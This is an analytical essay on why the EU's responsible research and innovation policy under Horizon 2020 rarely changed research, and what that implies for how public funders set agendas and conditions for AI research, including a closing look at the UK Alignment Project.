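# What the EU's responsible research and innovation programme implies for governing AI research

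## What the EU programme set out to do

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a European Union policy of aligning research with the values, needs and expectations of society while the research is under way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took up the term in 2011 and applied it from 2014 to 2020 across Horizon 2020, a research funding programme worth nearly €80 billion. The policy covered projects on artificial intelligence, quantum computing, graphene and the human brain. Its rationale is that a technology is easier to change early than late, so scientists, companies, officials and citizens should discuss its purpose and dangers before products reach the market. The Commission changed what it meant by RRI several times, and the version it put into practice was much narrower than the one some of its officials had wanted.

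### How the EU pays for research

About every seven years, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pass a law called a framework programme that sets a budget and broad objectives. Horizon 2020 was the eighth. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1291/2013* (2013) gave it €77.0 billion: €24.4 billion for "excellent science", €17.0 billion for "industrial leadership", €29.7 billion for "societal challenges" such as health and energy, and the rest for smaller headings. It barred EU funding for human reproductive cloning, heritable changes to the human genome and the creation of embryos solely for research, and it required all funded work to be civilian.

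The Commission writes work programmes based on that law. Each usually covers two years and sets out the topics on which researchers can apply for funding. A topic opens as a call for proposals with a deadline. Groups of universities, institutes and companies, mostly from several countries, write proposals to fit the topic, and outside evaluators score them against published award criteria. Proposals that score high enough go through a separate ethics appraisal, and the winners then sign a grant agreement that sets conditions on the funding. Applicants to the European Research Council, which had €13.1 billion of Horizon 2020's money, choose their own topics instead.

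A policy like RRI can enter this chain at several points, some much stronger than others. Applicants read the call and write for the people who will score them, so if the wording about responsibility appears only in the law, they lose nothing by ignoring it.

### Genetically modified crops and nanotechnology

*An unfinished journey* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) traces RRI to a loss of public trust around the turn of the century, after mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry and the fight over genetically modified (GM) food. Officials in Brussels had mixed motives for wanting citizens more involved in science. They thought it democratic, hoped that early criticism would improve research, and believed that Europe's economy depended on new technologies, which people would have to accept.

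GM crops became the standard cautionary example. *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), written by outside experts for the European Commission, counts more than €300 million of EU spending on GM safety research since 1982. Yet in 2009 farmers in only six member states grew GM crops, on fewer than 100,000 hectares in total, compared with more than 100 million hectares worldwide. The report describes this as one of many cases in which developers considered society's concerns too late and large investments came to little.

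Public refusal may be more than a loss to avoid, because some people may have had objections that safety research could not settle. de Saille (2015), in *Innovating innovation policy*, gives an objection to sterile GM plants that would stand even if the plants were perfectly safe. Subsistence farmers in poor countries would have to find cash for fresh seed every season instead of saving it from the last crop.

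Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, looked likely to cause the next such fight, and de Saille found in the policy documents a desire not to repeat the "failure" of GM. In 2008 the Commission adopted a voluntary code of conduct for the field. The code included a disputed principle that researchers should remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations.

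De Saille traces the phrase "responsible research and innovation" to a 2007 workshop on nanotechnology in the Netherlands, where participants already understood it in two ways. Some took it to mean getting new products successfully to market, which they saw as the responsible use of public research money. Others took it to include halting lines of research that were too risky, even very profitable ones. The Commission never settled which of these it meant.

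### From the Brussels workshop to Horizon Europe

RRI began partly as a way to preserve a department within the Commission. After a new director-general took over research policy in 2010, the Commission abolished the directorate for science and society and moved its remaining staff, about 40 people, into a unit named "Ethics and Gender". *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation* (Griessler, Braun and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that calls the new term a "survival strategy". One official recalled that the staff came up with the term during a day-long brainstorming session on how to make their work more politically relevant.

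On 16 and 17 May 2011 the Commission brought academics, consultants and research funders to Brussels and asked them to help define RRI, which few of them had heard of. According to de Saille, most of the working groups described a moral duty to protect the environment and meet social needs. But when the participants voted on what to include in the framework, "market-uptake and technological progress" beat "stewardship". On 23 April 2012 the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, gave RRI its first high-level backing. She told a conference in Odense, Denmark, by video link that research must respond to society's needs and reflect its values.

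How far the EU should go was the subject of the 2013 options paper. Its authors compared four courses:

1. leaving things as they were;
2. "improved business as usual", which meant applying RRI criteria across the EU's own funding programmes and paying for research on RRI itself;
3. voluntary coordination with member states, companies and other funders, using codes of conduct, standards and public purchasing;
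4. a binding EU law.

They doubted that member states would support a law, or that the EU had the power to pass one, and they expected it to cost companies and research institutes money. They preferred voluntary coordination, complemented by the changes to EU funding. Owen and colleagues and de Saille both interpret the outcome in Horizon 2020 as improved business as usual.

The Commission's 2011 proposal for Horizon 2020 contained no separate programme for science and society. De Saille found the phrase "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) in one of the proposal's introductory paragraphs, so Griessler and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that it left out RRI altogether. The European Parliament asked for more. The law of December 2013 included a dedicated budget line, "Science with and for Society". It also listed "responsible research and innovation including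 gender" among fifteen cross-cutting issues that every part of the programme had to consider, along with climate change, small businesses and researchers' careers.

The high point came in November 2014, when a conference in Rome produced the *Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* (2014). The participants called on EU institutions, governments, funders and companies to make RRI a central objective of all relevant policies, but had no power to make anyone do so. Carlos Moedas, the new research commissioner, gave his first public speech there, according to CORDIS, the Commission's public record of the projects it funds. In June 2015 he announced different priorities: "Open Innovation, Open Science and Open to the World".

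EU support for RRI declined from then on. In 2019 the Commission dissolved the unit that ran the dedicated line and moved its staff to the open science unit. Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, has no dedicated line, and Griessler and colleagues found that RRI had almost disappeared from its founding texts.

### Six keys and four process dimensions

René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, wrote the definition that most later authors start from. He describes RRI as an open process in which innovators and others in society respond to one another, so that innovation and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Two quite different working versions developed around this definition.

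Academics mostly used four process dimensions, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013 and a British research council adopted the following year. Anticipation means considering the research's possible effects, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and purposes. Inclusion means involving people from outside the laboratory, and responsiveness means changing course based on what the researchers and others find. Responsiveness matters most, because a team can do the other three without changing its research.

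The Commission divided responsible research and innovation into six "keys", which Meier and Byland (2020) describe in *A new Horizon for Society*. Public engagement meant exchanges in which citizens and organisations could contribute to research and its agenda. Gender equality applied to the make-up of teams and committees and to the content of research. Science education ranged from teaching to making scientific careers more attractive. Open access covered publications and data. Ethics included research integrity, compliance with ethical principles and acceptability to society. Governance meant changing institutions so that the other five would last.

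Owen and colleagues recall that academics "scratched their heads" at this list, and offer a bureaucratic explanation for it. The keys matched existing lines of activity in the Commission's earlier science and society programme, so staff and budgets could continue under a new name. Researchers recognised the keys, and officials could write them into funding calls and count the results with indicators. Governance proved too hard to put into a work programme, so often only five of the six keys remained.

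Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten were early advocates of the academic version, which lost, so they are hardly neutral. But Griessler and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that policymakers found the academic version vague, hard to communicate and hard to carry out in a political setting. The complaint is fair, because it is easier for an official to check whether a project has published its data than whether its team was reflexive. De Saille points out that most of the keys restate goals from a 2001 Commission paper on involving citizens in government, so they were not only a way to save budgets.

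A hypothetical example shows the drawback of this choice. Suppose a team wants to build software that reads emotions from schoolchildren's faces. It can recruit as many women as men, publish openly, give talks in schools, obtain ethical clearance for its data and hold a public event. It would then satisfy a lenient reading of the keys without anyone having asked whether schools should have such software. Taking the process dimensions seriously would have required starting with that question.

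### How much money was involved

The dedicated line had a budget of €462.2 million, which was 0.6% of Horizon 2020's €77,028.3 million. The European Research Council had 28 times as much. The line had grown fivefold in cash terms from the €88 million that Griessler and colleagues give for its predecessor in the programme that ended in 2006. But total EU research funding had also grown, so the line's share had risen only from a little under 0.5%, based on the €19.3 billion total that de Saille reports for the earlier programme.

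Some RRI funding came from outside the dedicated line. Meier and Byland put the sum earmarked for RRI under industrial leadership and societal challenges at €0.5 billion, or about 1% of those two headings. *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest count, €1.88 billion by mid-2020, or about 2.4% of Horizon 2020, in more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The largest is also generous, because a project on batteries or robots that touches one RRI theme may spend most of its grant on other work.

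### Legitimacy, direction and risk

The people who promoted RRI had several aims for it, which need to be considered separately because an arrangement can achieve one and miss the others.

A decision has process legitimacy when people accept it, whatever the result, because the decision-makers acted openly and heard those affected. For example, a public funder deciding whether to pay for an AI system that predicts which families need a visit from social services might hold hearings with families and social workers and publish its reasons. A parent who argued against the project may then accept the decision to fund it.

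Research direction means which questions researchers study, which methods they use and what they leave alone. A funder can change it by, for example, moving money from ever larger language models to speech recognition for Europe's less widely spoken languages.

Research risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from doing research or using its results. If a team trains an AI model that designs proteins, someone might use it to design a toxin. A funder can lower that risk by making the team restrict access to the model until outside specialists have tested it, without necessarily changing the direction of the research.

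The documents and advocates of RRI emphasised different aims. In the Horizon 2020 regulation, EU legislators wanted outreach to "generate and sustain public support" for the programme, which is a rather thin form of legitimacy. The nanotechnology code dealt largely with risk. Von Schomberg and the other early advocates cared most about steering innovation towards society's problems, though they also wanted to assess its dangers. Success at one aim is poor evidence of success at another, because a fair and open hearing can still approve a reckless project.

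The programme's approach assumed that researchers needed a public funder's money. In publicly funded AI research, a university, institute or company works with a grant from a body such as the Commission, which picks the topics, scores the proposals and can attach conditions to the money. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and pay for their main research from revenue and investors' capital. They choose their own questions and can start work without a public funder's call for proposals, evaluation or ethics appraisal. The experts of 2013 did consider private companies when they recommended codes of conduct, voluntary standards and public purchasing, but Horizon 2020 promoted RRI mainly among organisations that applied for its money.

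## Why the programme rarely changed research

According to Novitzky and colleagues, a survey reached more than 3,100 holders of Horizon 2020 grants, and the vast majority were unfamiliar with RRI. The survey, covered in *Report on the Researchers’ Survey* (Bührer, Lindner and colleagues, 2017), questioned researchers across Europe for MoRRI, a project that built a monitoring system for the policy. Novitzky and colleagues give no figure for other researchers, although MoRRI's *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible Research and Innovation* also covered researchers without EU funding.

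Researchers can work responsibly without knowing the Commission's name for it, and Novitzky and colleagues are careful not to call those who don't know it irresponsible. But if researchers have never heard of a policy, it can affect them only through the rules under which they compete for funding. RRI's effect on them therefore depended a good deal on how far those rules included it.

### How far RRI got

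Two studies traced responsible research and innovation through Horizon 2020. Novitzky and colleagues covered all 19 programme lines, the parts of Horizon 2020 with their own aims and work programmes. They collected documents from each line, from strategy papers to calls, proposal templates and evaluation forms, for all three rounds of work programmes. They interviewed 257 people from seven groups involved in the programme. They also used software to search the published objectives of 13,644 projects, using 10 to 12 keywords for each of the six keys, and gave each project a score per key.

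RRI appeared in the strategy papers and general descriptions of most parts of Horizon 2020. It was less prominent in the calls for proposals, and most programme lines did not include it in their award criteria. People working on projects knew far less about it than the official documents suggested, and those who used the term often had little idea what the Commission meant by it.

In *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at eight of the 19 lines. They compared the overall strategy, the two-year work programmes and the individual calls, and drew on 112 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, with 11 to 18 per line. The interviewees included applicants, project coordinators, evaluators, Commission officials, business people and members of civil society organisations.

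| Programme line | Budget | How far Tabarés and colleagues found RRI |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | €13.0 billion | Nowhere, though a few applicants took up single keys on their own initiative |
| Industrial technologies | €13.0 billion | Some aspects in projects |
| Researcher training and mobility (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions) | €6.1 billion | Work programme from 2016; below that, mostly single keys |
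| Food and farming | €3.7 billion | Work programme, calls, award criteria and projects |
| Environment and climate | €3.0 billion | Work programme, some calls and some projects; contradictory on award criteria |
| Security | €1.7 billion | Work programme and calls, but little in projects |
| Nuclear energy (Euratom) | €1.6 billion (2014 to 2018) | Nowhere |
| Widening participation | €0.9 billion | Work programme from 2016 |

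Tabarés and colleagues contradict themselves on the environment line. In their results, they group it with the lines where RRI never reached the award criteria, but in their conclusion they say RRI reached every level there. The results are probably right, because their detailed account of the line mentions calls, projects and project reviews but no award criterion. If so, food was the only line where RRI reached every level, and it had about 9% of the roughly €43 billion in the eight lines. Nearly two thirds went to the research council, industrial technologies and Euratom, which left RRI out of their work programmes, calls and award criteria.

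The two studies overlap too much for their agreement to count as confirmation. Both came out of NewHoRRIzon, a project the Commission funded to promote RRI. They share four authors, and the 112 interviews are probably among the 257.

Both studies also measured words and awareness rather than what the scientists did in the laboratory. A robotics team might drop a design after talking to nurses and still score nothing because its published objectives never mentioned engagement, while a team that copied the right phrases would score well. Neither study had a comparison group, such as similar projects outside the policy's reach, so nobody can tell from them how different the research would have been without RRI. That the programme rarely changed research is therefore an inference, based on the fact that the policy seldom touched the decisions through which it could have changed anything and few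 of the people concerned knew about it. I would be surprised if the inference were wrong.

NewHoRRIzon's assessment describes the programme lines as they stood by 2018, and the 13,644 projects are fewer than two fifths of the 35,426 that the Commission eventually funded. Later rounds could have gone better, but the early signs were mixed. *Responsible Research and Innovation in H2020* (Braun, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) found that some lines paid more attention to RRI with each work programme and others dropped it.

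### Following one requirement down the chain

One example is how the widening participation line, which supported research institutes in countries with weaker research systems, handled the requirement to involve people from outside research. Despite the 2013 law, the line's first work programme, for 2014 and 2015, did not mention RRI. From 2016, it included one general sentence, which said that the work programme was in line with RRI and that this meant, among other things, "engaging society".

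Tabarés and colleagues found no mention of RRI in the calls under the work programme. Many project coordinators did not know the concept, and neither did several of the national contact points, who advise applicants in each country. One interviewee described RRI as a policy matter that researchers have to tick off in their applications before getting on with the research. Some projects did engage the public or publish openly, but they had no reason to connect this with the work programme's sentence on RRI.

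Elsewhere the requirement got further, at least on paper. Under the general annexes to the last work programme, evaluators of research projects were to consider, "where relevant", the use of stakeholder knowledge when they scored a proposal's excellence. Braun and colleagues welcomed the wording but pointed out that it could be deleted at will from individual programme lines, and often seemed to be. The wording could not have helped in the widening line, which paid for networking and support activities, not research.

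Some requirements also remained in name but lost their meaning. The security line's documents listed citizens among the people to involve, but further explanations showed that "citizens" meant practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, applicants had to list ethical issues in a table, but evaluators had instructions to ignore ethics because a separate ethics appraisal would cover it. Applicants therefore treated the table as boxes to fill in.

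Applicants for these grants had limited pages and about six out of seven proposals failed, so they had good reason to write about whatever earned points. The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) puts the success rate at 14.4% for these grants and 12.9% for the European Research Council.

### The research council and the food programme

The European Research Council and the food line are the two extremes. Scientists run the council, and excellence is its only award criterion. Its programme documents never used the term RRI. Interviewees knew about open access, and some knew about ethics or gender equality, but hardly any knew of RRI, the concept meant to connect them. One interviewee saw RRI as an unnecessary burden that took up proposal space and so lowered the chance of winning.

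The food line already favoured a "multi-actor approach", in which researchers work with farmers, companies and others who might use the results. RRI fitted in easily and reached every level down to the award criteria. But Tabarés and colleagues call this "de facto RRI", meaning responsible habits that already existed in a field, rather than RRI as the Commission had defined it. The one complete success may therefore owe more to how agricultural researchers already worked than to the policy.

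Even there the results were uneven. Researchers struggled to reach farm workers and grocery retailers, and one interviewee thought a project might need a year or more before its members understood one another, which is a long time in a grant of three to five years. Ethics was usually limited to data management plans, consent forms and a privacy policy. Larger questions, such as who has rights to the genetic resources of modified plants or how to treat animals, got much less attention. When one researcher tried to introduce RRI into a project, colleagues seemed to take it as a suggestion that they had been irresponsible until then.

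### Was it only badly implemented?

The people who studied the policy most closely tend to think the idea was sound but poorly carried out. NewHoRRIzon's *Lacking integration of societal needs and ethical concerns* (2019) argues this most firmly. Politicians had repeatedly backed RRI, and hundreds of researchers and others had joined the project's workshops, eager to work on ethical concerns and the needs of society. Yet the Commission never explained the concept clearly or carried it through to the award criteria, so applicants had no reason to plan for it. On this view, the remedy is fairly mechanical. Applicants should write RRI into their tasks and budgets, evaluation panels should score it or include someone who understands it, and a permanent centre should advise everyone involved.

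The "Science with and for Society" funding line paid for guides and tools, but people working in other lines did not use them or did not know about them. Contact points in several lines lacked the skills to help applicants. The European Commission concluded that promoting cross-cutting issues without dedicated budgets or instruments had caused difficulties, and that nobody was responsible for some of these issues. It also found that its research departments lost knowledge quickly because so many staff moved on. In the directorate-general for research, 27% of staff were on contracts, and contract agents can stay for six years at most.

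RRI was also one of fifteen cross-cutting issues, and an official or applicant with that many to consider will pick the ones that somebody checks. *Evaluation study on the implementation of cross-cutting issues in Horizon 2020*, by Naujokaitytė, Mačiulienė and colleagues, examined all fifteen for the Commission's final evaluation. Research Professional News' *Horizon 2020 programme had too many and overlapping political priorities, study finds* reports that such a study recommended having fewer priorities and defining them more narrowly.

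But the claim of consistent political support is hard to accept. Owen and colleagues recall that von Schomberg left the responsible department in 2012, that others soon followed, and that the remaining staff had too little backing to take RRI much beyond the keys. A new commissioner then brought other priorities. The enthusiasm in the workshops is also weak evidence, since people who dislike RRI don't usually volunteer for them.

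The Commission could enforce a requirement when it wanted to. Under Horizon Europe, public bodies, research organisations and universities must have a gender equality plan to be eligible for funding. Nobody set a comparable condition for public engagement or for the process dimensions. "Poor implementation" is therefore accurate, but it leaves out that people who controlled the funding chose not to give RRI any weight.

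Thorough implementation would not have been enough either. Nearly every call in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions included an ethics table, but this led only to completed tables. Tabarés and colleagues favour specific award criteria but admit that these could reinforce box-ticking, and they suggest monitoring and guidance to prevent it.

### An ambitious idea cut down to six keys

Owen and colleagues argue that the programme had already failed before the first call for proposals opened, when RRI was reduced to six keys. Their version of RRI was meant to go well beyond the risk and ethics assessments that the EU had funded since the 1980s and 1990s. It would have changed the whole innovation system, including the assumption that governments should help bring new technology to market and otherwise not interfere. If the reduction to six keys explains the failure, even perfect implementation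 of the keys would not have changed the choice of research problems.

The keys were already narrower than the vision of responsible research and innovation, and they encouraged even narrower interpretations. Tabarés and colleagues found that gender equality mostly meant the number of women in a team, public engagement often meant telling people about results, and ethics meant data protection. According to Owen and colleagues, some grantees embraced the keys, some tried to stretch them to fit the larger vision, and others quietly ignored them.

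Cutting RRI down to six keys can hardly be the main reason that it changed so little, because the more ambitious version ran into much the same problem in the UK. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted the four process dimensions, yet Owen and colleagues describe the uptake of responsible innovation in the UK as patchy and uneven too. They attribute this to competing ideas in universities about what counts as responsible behaviour, and to the rewards attached to those ideas. The UK is only one case, however, and British researchers worked under many of the same pressures as researchers elsewhere.

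The milder claim that people knew the keys but did not know RRI holds up better. A member of a Marie Skłodowska-Curie alumni group said the name meant nothing to researchers, although they were aware of the issues it covered. No one would have guessed from the keys that together they were meant to be a way of choosing research.

### A system built for growth

A third group of explanations starts from what EU research funding is for. *Horizon 2020* was supposed to make Europe more competitive, and a policy of asking whether society wants a product fits awkwardly in a programme meant to get products to market. Tabarés and colleagues argue that growth is the primary objective of European research policy, and that its tension with the newer aim of addressing society's problems seemed to "suffocate" RRI. Novitzky (2020), in *Needed*, similarly argues that RRI competed with the Commission's other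 goals, including excellence and economic value, and that the resulting compromises left RRI out.

In the industrial technologies line, some interviewees feared that open access, ethical standards and limits on collaboration with adversary countries would put them at a disadvantage, and they described business's contribution to society mainly in economic terms. In the security line, secrecy and commercial interests narrowed the discussion further. Braun and colleagues found that projects on early-stage technologies often worked from roadmaps that reflected the views of multinational companies, academic experts and national policymakers.

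But concern for growth does not fully explain the pattern across the programme lines. The European Research Council had no commercial mission and did less with RRI than any line except Euratom. The food line, which aimed for competitive supply, processing and marketing chains, did the most. Concern for growth apparently does not prevent a programme from involving outsiders, especially when they are farmers and companies with an interest in the results, though it probably affects which outsiders it involves.

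There is also some evidence that companies were more willing than this explanation suggests. *The role of civil society organisations in European responsible research and innovation* (2018) used a survey and interviews to examine projects in the EU's Competitiveness and Innovation Programme. The Commission had expected civil society organisations to speak up for society in such projects, but universities and companies were just as active. The researchers took this as a sign that the policy had succeeded better than expected. However, participants were describing their own conduct, and the programme ran alongside the framework programme that preceded Horizon 2020, so it is unclear how much of this activity the EU's RRI policy caused.

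### Excellence and scientific freedom

Many researchers thought that the policy ought to fail, at least in basic science, and their argument should not be dismissed as resistance to change. Judging proposals on scientific merit alone protects research from the preferences of whoever is in power. Requiring applicants to show that their research is socially desirable would let officials impose those preferences again. It would also favour applicants who are good at describing benefits that nobody can foresee, and leave less room in proposals for the science. Interviewees made several of these points, and some added that scientists doing basic research need not justify it to society in this way at all.

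The objection is a convincing explanation of what happened at the council. Tabarés and colleagues found that the most common and persistent barriers were cultural, such as conflicts with beliefs about what science is for. The objection also explains why the staff who coach applicants were sceptical. Their scepticism is a practical obstacle for any funder, because researchers listen to the people who help them win grants.

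None of these studies tested whether attention to RRI makes research worse, so they don't show whether the objection is correct. The argument from freedom is much weaker outside the council, because the Commission set the topics for most of Horizon 2020. A scientist who applies for money to improve border surveillance has already accepted a political decision about what to study. Giving travellers some say in that decision would change who makes it without making the scientist less free.

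The definition of excellence can also change. Horizon Europe counts open science practices, such as sharing data, towards a proposal's excellence score, and Owen and colleagues think it may be the first public research funder in the world to do so. Researchers can reasonably object to a particular addition, but it is harder to argue that excellence has a natural definition that funders must never change.

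### A discussion that cannot change the decision

There is a good argument that RRI would not have steered research even if researchers had understood it and carried it out willingly, because almost no part of the process gave participants power over decisions.

Suppose the Commission invites proposals for software that detects suspicious behaviour in crowds. A team wins the grant, and in its second year it holds a well-run discussion with local residents, civil liberties groups and the police. The residents argue that no city should have such software. By then the Commission has chosen the topic, evaluators have chosen the team, and the team has signed an agreement to do the work. The team can blur faces or delete footage sooner, but it cannot act on the main objection without giving up the project.

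The discussion may still earn process legitimacy if the residents feel that the team heard them, but it does not change the direction of the research. Similarly, even an excellent list of dangers from participants reduces research risk only if someone then restricts access, changes an experiment or stops it. A discussion can govern research only if the decision is still open when it takes place and the person making the decision can act on what the participants say.

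The evidence from Horizon 2020 is consistent with this, although nobody designed a study to test it. Some people interviewed for the Commission's final evaluation saw its consultations as a way to legitimise its existing priorities. According to the evaluation, consultation also favoured the dominant research organisations over newcomers and civil society, especially when it took place through informal channels. At project level, a national contact point for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions said that involvement usually meant communication, with little chance for outsiders to influence the research. An interviewee from the nuclear line said, "A real technical problem needs to be solved without the public."

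This argument shouldn't be pushed too far, because people can change their minds without being forced to. In the food line, interviewees valued conversations with outside advisory boards. In the environment line, one interviewee reported that favourable comments on RRI in project reviews had encouraged partners to involve more people in their next proposals. Reviewers' comments are a modest influence, but these reached partners who were about to make a new decision. Persuasion depends on researchers being willing to listen, though, and it is least reliable where a lot of money or prestige depends on continuing the work.

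The ethics appraisal was compulsory, and in practice it mostly led researchers to sort out consent and data protection. Both are worth having, but a body that can delay a project over a missing consent form still will not change the direction of research if it has no remit to ask whether the project should exist.

This explanation connects the different results better than the others do. It accounts for why a clearer definition, a richer concept or friendlier researchers would each have helped only a little, and it does not assume that anyone acted in bad faith. It is also the least tested, because outsiders had real power over the choice of research in so few Horizon 2020 cases. Anyone designing a new arrangement should treat decision power as probably necessary to steer research against the wishes of those doing it, but should not assume that it is sufficient.

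### What the policy left behind

Defenders of RRI can point to effects that a count of award criteria would miss. Owen and colleagues think its most enduring legacy may be the community that grew up around it. By 2020 the dedicated line had funded about 150 projects, which brought together social scientists, engineers and people outside universities, including many from beyond Europe. Norway's research council built RRI into its biotechnology programme, Digital Life, and China mentioned responsible innovation in its science plan for 2016 to 2021. People now know more about how to run joint projects with citizens and why institutions resist them.

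Building this expertise was a real achievement, and a later funder would have to pay to rebuild it from nothing. But it is different from changing the research that the other 99% of the budget paid for. Owen and colleagues concede this about information technology, where RRI projects often ran alongside the main technical ones as "sister projects" and did not create a self-sustaining culture.

De facto RRI, meaning responsible habits that existed without the label, is a more awkward argument for the defenders. Many nuclear researchers had experience of public engagement, and people in several lines took gender equality or data protection seriously. Food projects that brought together foresters, geneticists and ecologists uncovered differences of outlook among the scientists. But where such habits came from elsewhere, they show that research can be responsible without the EU's policy, and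 the policy cannot take credit for them.

The Commission's final evaluation drew on twelve outside studies, more than 1,000 interviews and a public consultation with 1,818 replies. According to the evaluation, the dedicated line helped put RRI on the political agenda across Europe, and 206 organisations developed gender equality plans through the line's projects. The evaluation also reports 381 "institutional change actions" against a target of 100.

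That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. There was no baseline, the count includes changes at the level of individual scientists, and the Commission admits that it set some of Horizon 2020's targets badly. The result may be nearly four times the target as much because the target was too low as because the policy worked. In the consultation, 66% of respondents agreed that Horizon 2020 had supported cooperation between science and society. Only 6% thought it had not done enough, but this still made it the most disputed of the programme's objectives. The respondents had chosen to reply, and their approval is weak evidence that cooperation altered any research.

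The evaluation offers almost no evidence on that point. The Commission found the indicators of societal impact generally inadequate, and said that the lack of monitoring made the programme's broader effects on society hard to assess. It also noted that criteria centred on scientific excellence had made it harder for civil society organisations to take part. The evaluation's lessons for future programmes cover wider participation, simpler procedures, better use of results, support for women in research and closer links with other funds, but do not mention RRI.

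## Setting the agenda for publicly funded AI research

A public funder settles most of the research direction before any proposal arrives, when it divides up its budget and writes the topics. Suppose a health ministry offers €50 million for AI that discovers drugs and €2 million for testing whether the AI already in hospitals works equally well on all patients. Most applicants will apply for the drug funding, and reflection within the drug projects won't produce the missing tests. RRI mostly came in after this stage, as a task for each team working on a topic the Commission had already chosen.

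### Who decides what a call asks for

Under Horizon Europe, the Commission first adopts a multi-year strategic plan. Its officials then draft the work programmes, taking advice from experts, companies, universities and campaign groups. A programme committee of national government representatives votes on each draft, which passes if at least 55% of member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. The Commission then adopts the final version. For the European Research Council, a council of scientists writes the work programme instead.

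Outsiders have the most influence while officials are still drafting a funding topic. For example, if a draft topic offers money for software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, a nurses' union could ask the Commission to fund trials of existing software instead. Once the Commission has published the topic, a team that proposes such trials is outside its scope and will probably not be funded. But the union has to see the draft in time and know which official can change it. Large research organisations with offices in Brussels find this much easier, which fits the Horizon 2020 evaluation's finding that informal consultation favoured them.

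Public consultations are open to everyone, but they usually deal with broader questions. Before proposing the programme for 2028 to 2034, the Commission held one from February to May 2025. It received 2,034 survey responses and 462 position papers, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Citizens made up 26% of respondents, or roughly 530 people, academics 22% and public authorities 13%. The consultation was about EU funding for competitiveness, so respondents could more easily comment on how to pursue that aim than on whether it should come first. Those who knew Horizon Europe complained mainly about the application procedure and how long it took, probably because they apply for grants.

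A funder that wanted more people to influence its agenda could publish draft topics with a proposed budget for each, then explain in writing which comments it had accepted. This would cost little, but it would lengthen a process that applicants already find slow.

### Leaving the choice to researchers

The funder can instead keep its calls open, let researchers propose what they like and attach conditions on responsible conduct. René Repasi, who is steering part of the next programme through the European Parliament, makes the usual argument for this, that researchers are "best placed to judge which research questions hold the greatest long-term potential" (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, 2026). The argument is particularly strong for AI, which changes faster than officials can write topics. The Commission wants to cut the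 maximum wait for a grant to seven months, but even then a topic near the end of a two-year work programme could be well out of date before the research began.

Open calls also protect academic freedom. Officials who specify the method as well as the problem are doing part of the scientist's job, and a government could use detailed topics to keep awkward questions off the agenda. Researchers may still study other subjects, but that freedom is of little use to someone who needs expensive computing power and can find funding only for the official topic.

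Even an open call favours some kinds of research, depending on what applicants want to do and what reviewers admire. If building more capable models is the surest way to a good career, many proposals will aim to do that. Grant conditions can make each project more careful without changing the mix of projects. Applicants cannot correct the mix either, because only the funder sees all the proposals.

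The next EU programme is likely to have more open topics. The European Commission proposed making them the default, with fewer topics and shorter descriptions. According to the negotiating text in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), national governments want a balance between open calls and set topics, but also want topic descriptions to avoid excessive detail about methods. Shorter, less detailed descriptions would leave less room for requirements such as involving patients in the design of a medical AI system. The Commission would have to put such requirements into general award criteria or funding conditions. General rules would be less likely to be dropped between the work programme and the individual call, as happened in Horizon 2020, but they would be vaguer.

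### Reserving money for AI safety

Earmarking money for a particular kind of research is the most direct way to get more of it. The Alignment Project, which the UK government launched in 2025, does this for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, runs the project. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. The project can also offer researchers computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

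The UK AI Security Institute chose the direction of its research fund before anyone applied. Its *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Work outside these questions, such as building a faster chatbot, is not eligible, so the institute does not have to rely on a paragraph about responsibility in the proposal. An earmark like this is easy to check and gives people in other fields a reason to move into safety research.

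The main doubt is whether the money pays for research that would have happened anyway. AI companies have commercial reasons to study alignment, since customers don't want software agents that ignore instructions. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the fund's backers, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Sceptics could argue that taxpayers are subsidising research the companies need, while defenders could reply that the government has persuaded companies to pay for researchers they do not employ, who are freer to publish unwelcome results. The institute could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed a grant, since the fund added little if most of them did the same work with other money.

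Companies have little reason to pay for some kinds of safety research, such as independent tests that could embarrass them, methods that would help their competitors just as much, and studies of harms to people who are not their customers. A public funder with a small budget would probably contribute more by funding this work than by funding research that already has commercial backers. It would also need to keep companies that contribute money out of decisions about which of these projects to fund.

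The two questions are fairly narrow, which makes it harder for researchers to relabel ordinary AI work as safety. But both rest on the assumption that somebody will build advanced AI. The fund aims to lower research risk and offers little to researchers who want to ask whether a certain kind of system is worth building or who would benefit from it. Ministers presented the project partly as a way to increase public confidence in AI as it spreads through public services. If the research succeeds, it may therefore speed up the use of AI, which is good only if the confidence is deserved.

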